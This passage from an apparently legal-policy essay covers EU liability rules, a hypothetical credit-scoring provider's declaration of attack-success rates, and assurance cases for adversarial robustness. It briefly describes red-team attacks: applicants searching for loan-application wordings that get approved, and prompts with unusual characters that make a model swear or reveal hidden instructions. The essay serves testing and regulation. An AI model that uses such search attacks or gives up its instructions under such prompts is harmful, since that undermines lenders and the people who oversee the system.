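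Under Article 13 of the directive, the burglar's part in the attack doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. Recital 55 gives the example of a third party who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. The owner therefore doesn't have to settle whether the attacker was "unauthorised", a difficult question under Article 15(5) of the AI Act. The rule helps the owner only if the lock is defective. The court may reduce the compensation if the owner was at fault, for instance by failing to install a security update through negligence.

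A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, unless national law rules out this defence. Recital 52 refers to the most advanced knowledge accessible, expressly not the manufacturer's own knowledge, so a company that tested ten printed photographs and never tried a mask couldn't rely on its own ignorance. A manufacturer also can't avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose after the sale, if the cause was software under its control or a missing safety update. It therefore remains responsible while it can still update the product, even if its declaration describes the system on a single day.

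### A declaration that an observation could contradict

The provider could prevent much of the dispute over the 2% by stating what would prove its figures wrong. The following declaration for the hypothetical credit-scoring system uses invented numbers, dates and tests.

| Item | Declaration (all details invented) | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong approvals | With one attempt each, version 4.2 approves 2.0% of applications that a lender should refuse (200 of 10,000; 95% interval 1.7% to 2.3%) | 36 or more approvals in an audit of 1,000 such applications from the same population |
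| Wrong refusals | It refuses 6.0% of creditworthy applications (600 of 10,000; 95% interval 5.5% to 6.5%) | 85 or more refusals in an audit of 1,000 such applications |
| Population | First applications to four online lenders in Spain in 2027, for up to €20,000; staff checked each one against payslips and a credit register | Evidence that the applications came from elsewhere, such as bank branches |
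| Success under search | Attackers obtain a loan for 3% of 400 applications that deserve refusal with 1 attempt, 9% with 10 and 31% with 100 (95% intervals 2% to 5%, 7% to 12% and 27% to 36%) | 40 or more successes on 200 such applications, within 10 attempts, by testers who fit the next row |
| Attacker | Wants the loan for the full amount requested; knows the form and all advice published before the test; can change the job title and loan purpose; sees only "approved" or "refused"; may use an ordinary chatbot to find new wordings | Evidence that the testers knew less or could change less |
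| Testers and date | Three people from an outside firm, which the provider paid, over 20 working days in January 2028; they were still finding new successes at the end | Test records that show otherwise |
| Controls the bank must keep | Check income and debts against the register; accept at most five applications per person in 90 days; never show the score | Nothing: the figures don't apply without these controls |
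| Events that void the figures | A new model or approval threshold; the end of a control; a published wording that works for more than 10% of applicants who deserve refusal; in any case, 31 July 2028 | Nothing, but the provider must notify banks within five working days of learning of an event |

The thresholds allow for chance variation. Even if the true rate of wrong approvals were 2.3%, fewer than one in a hundred audits of 1,000 cases would find 36 or more. For the ten-attempt test, a true rate of 12% would give about 24 successes on 200 applications, so 40 would be far more than chance would plausibly produce.

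The figures for 10 and 100 attempts matter even though each person gets only five, because a broker can spread attempts over many clients. Attack tests give only a lower bound on what a better attacker could achieve. According to the note, the testers were still finding new successes, so the bank should expect more than 31% from an attacker who continues.

Under this declaration, the discovery of "project coordinator" wouldn't contradict the 9%, because the broker made 300 attempts. But it would void the figures once the wording was public, and the provider would then have five days to tell the bank. The declaration would have been true but would have expired, as any rating of such a system eventually does.

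A provider could abuse the last row. If the figures became void whenever attackers did better than stated, no observation could contradict them. Most events in the table are therefore ones a bank can check without measuring the overall error rate, and a test from before the event still counts against the provider. A provider could also avoid contradiction by declaring 60% where the test found 9%, but it would then have to explain to buyers, and perhaps to an authority, why anyone should use the system.

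The Act permits this much detail but doesn't clearly require it. The Omnibus comes closest to requiring it, in a rule about companies that take over the role of provider, for example by putting their own name on a high-risk system. The original provider has to tell these companies about "known limitations and failure modes" where this is relevant to their obligations. A bank that rebrands the scoring system may therefore learn more about its failures than a bank that only uses it.

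### Assurance cases

The declaration gives figures without explaining why a bank should trust them. Engineers can explain this with an assurance case, a structured argument that connects evidence to a claim. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues sketch two for language models, one for work with computer code and one for ordinary text. Each is a diagram in which a broad claim branches into narrower ones, supported by evidence such as test results. The diagrams also record the context of a claim and any counterclaims. In the code example, tests check that translated code still does the same thing as the original, and a counterclaim is that attackers may find complicated cases the safeguards miss.

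Their approach suits searchable systems because it assumes that some attacks will succeed. They judge a case by how well the system and its developers deal with those attacks, and want developers to revise the argument when new ones appear. They also define an attack by its result, because motives are often unclear. A failing wording that an honest applicant finds by accident would therefore count as an attack, just as the broker's would.

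In an assurance case for the credit-scoring system, the main claim might be that 9% of attackers succeed within ten attempts. It would depend on narrower claims, such as that the testers matched the described attacker and that the bank enforces its limit. The new wording would be a counterclaim to the assumption that attackers know only what was public in January 2028. It would not affect the claim about the bank's limit, so the provider could see that it has to repeat the attack test with the new wording but doesn't have to check the limit again.

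Bueno Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs*, connect such an argument to Article 15(5), linking each defence to the legal duty and to the attacks it is meant to stop. They count 23 duties in the Act that concern safety, cybersecurity, robustness or closely related matters, 15 of them for providers of high-risk systems. In their example, prompts with unusual characters make a model swear or reveal hidden instructions. Engineers can start with a simple filter, refine it as they test more characters, and finally retrain the model, which costs more.

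People still have to write these arguments by hand, and Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the arguments' use when laws or attacks change. A neat diagram can also make weak evidence look stronger than it is. If the only evidence at the bottom of the diagram is a test with one attempt per applicant, the diagram can't support a claim about ten attempts.

### Objections to declaring attack results

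A provider has good reason to withhold the wordings that worked in an attack, especially before it has fixed the failures, because they help attackers. It has less reason to withhold the success rates. A broker who reads that 31% of attackers succeed within 100 attempts still doesn't know what to write. The rates would help brokers choose which lender to target, but the provider can put them in the instructions for use, which go to deployers and needn't appear on a public website. Deployers need the rates, since a bank can't set a sensible limit on applications without knowing how quickly the success rate rises with the number of attempts.

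Small firms may find the tests expensive, mainly because they have to pay people who can imagine what applicants would write. Computing is a minor part of the cost, since 400 applications with 100 attempts each need at most 40,000 scores. A small provider could test 60 applications with ten attempts each. If five of the 60 applications succeeded, it could declare 8%, with an interval from about 4% to 18%. That is imprecise, but a bank would learn far more from it than from no figure.

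The law allows smaller firms to simplify their technical documentation and gives them some help with testing. Member States must have at least one regulatory sandbox running by August 2027. Providers may also test high-risk systems in real conditions with a deployer before sale, so a small firm could share the testing with a bank that wants the results. These measures do not shorten the instructions that the bank receives.

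Another objection is that banks couldn't compare rates from providers that assume different attackers, such as one who gets five attempts without seeing a score and one who gets 50 and sees it. Average error rates measured on different populations have the same problem, and a bare "2%" doesn't show that the populations differ. Providers could all test against one standard attacker for each type of product, and add others if their customers face different ones. The benchmarks that recital 74 asks the Commission to encourage could define that standard attacker.

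A standard attacker would make the last objection more serious, because providers would train their systems to pass the test. A provider could block 500 known wordings and cut its declared rate from 9% to 1%, while new wordings worked as well as before. Blocking the known ones is still worthwhile, since many applicants only copy what others have found. To measure how often new wordings work, an outside tester could write some for each round and keep them secret until the test is over. If the system then allowed 1% of the old attacks and 8% of the new ones, the provider should declare both rates.
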